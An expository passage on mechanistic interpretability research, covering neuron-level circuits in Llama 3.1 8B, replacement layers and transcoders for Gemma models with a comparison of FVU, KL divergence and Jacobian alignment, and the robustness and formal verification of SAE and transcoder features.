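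Arora and colleagues tested neurons in Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement, such as choosing between "is" and "are". They kept the neurons with the highest RelP scores and set all others to their average activations. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb. Circuits built from SAE features of the MLP output were about the same size, whereas earlier studies had found that circuits needed many more neurons than SAE features. Arora and colleagues argue that this was because the earlier studies used weaker attribution methods and analyzed MLP outputs, whose individual coordinates have no special role, instead of the neurons' own activations.

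A graph that includes all of a layer's neurons has no reconstruction error, and the error from pruning is a sum of contributions from known neurons, which a researcher can add back. However, the number of neurons makes the graph hard to interpret. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues found 257 important neurons and manually selected 23 with especially clear descriptions. They grouped these into steps such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For most groups, changing the activations altered the answer as expected. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the grouping by comparing which input tokens activate each neuron and which outputs it promotes.

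### Accuracy without the same mechanism

Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained gated layers of different widths to imitate a 10,240-neuron MLP layer of Gemma 3 4B. A layer with the same number of neurons reached an FVU of 0.023, and 72.6% of the original neurons had a close match in it. A layer with 1,280 neurons still explained about 85% of the variance, but only 0.9% of the original neurons had a match, so a layer of the same form as the original can reproduce most of its output with almost entirely different neurons.

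Transcoders trained in different ways on Gemma 3 4B show that the usual measures can also disagree with one another. Each of these has 32 active features per token:

| Training method | FVU | KL divergence | Jacobian alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 0.195 | 1.29 | 0.225 |
| Encoders start at neuron directions | 0.209 | 1.16 | 0.238 |
| Features activate only with an assigned neuron | 0.221 | 1.15 | 0.230 |
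| Penalty for features unlike small combinations of neurons | 0.213 | 1.38 | 0.232 |

The standard transcoder has the best FVU but the worst Jacobian alignment, so choosing by FVU alone would select the transcoder that responds to input changes least like the original layer. The transcoder with the worst FVU has the lowest KL divergence. These differences are small.

Much of the evidence for the more expressive designs is a lower reconstruction error. Part of that improvement may have no effect on the model's predictions, and part may come from units with no counterpart in the original layer. A lower FVU alone therefore does not show that a richer layer is more faithful. The evidence for MOLTs is somewhat stronger because they also improved Jacobian alignment, though on a different model from the one used to measure reconstruction.

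Averages over ordinary text can also hide large errors on unusual inputs. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) compared the 20 most active features before and after rewording a sentence. For transcoders on Gemma 2 2B, replacing one word with a synonym reduced the overlap (shared features divided by all features on either list) to 0.57 on average. Rephrasing the whole sentence reduced it to 0.31, or about nine shared features out of 20. Some of this change may be legitimate, because a model can process two similar sentences differently. GPT-2 itself changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the one-word substitutions.

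Ladner and Althoff also used formal verification to bound a replacement's largest error within a region around a sentence's internal representation. In GPT-2, the bounds grew in later layers and were generally larger for transcoders than for SAEs, whose task, reconstructing their input, is easier. Training a GPT-2 SAE to reduce its worst-case error lowered the bound by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of its 20 most active features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20.
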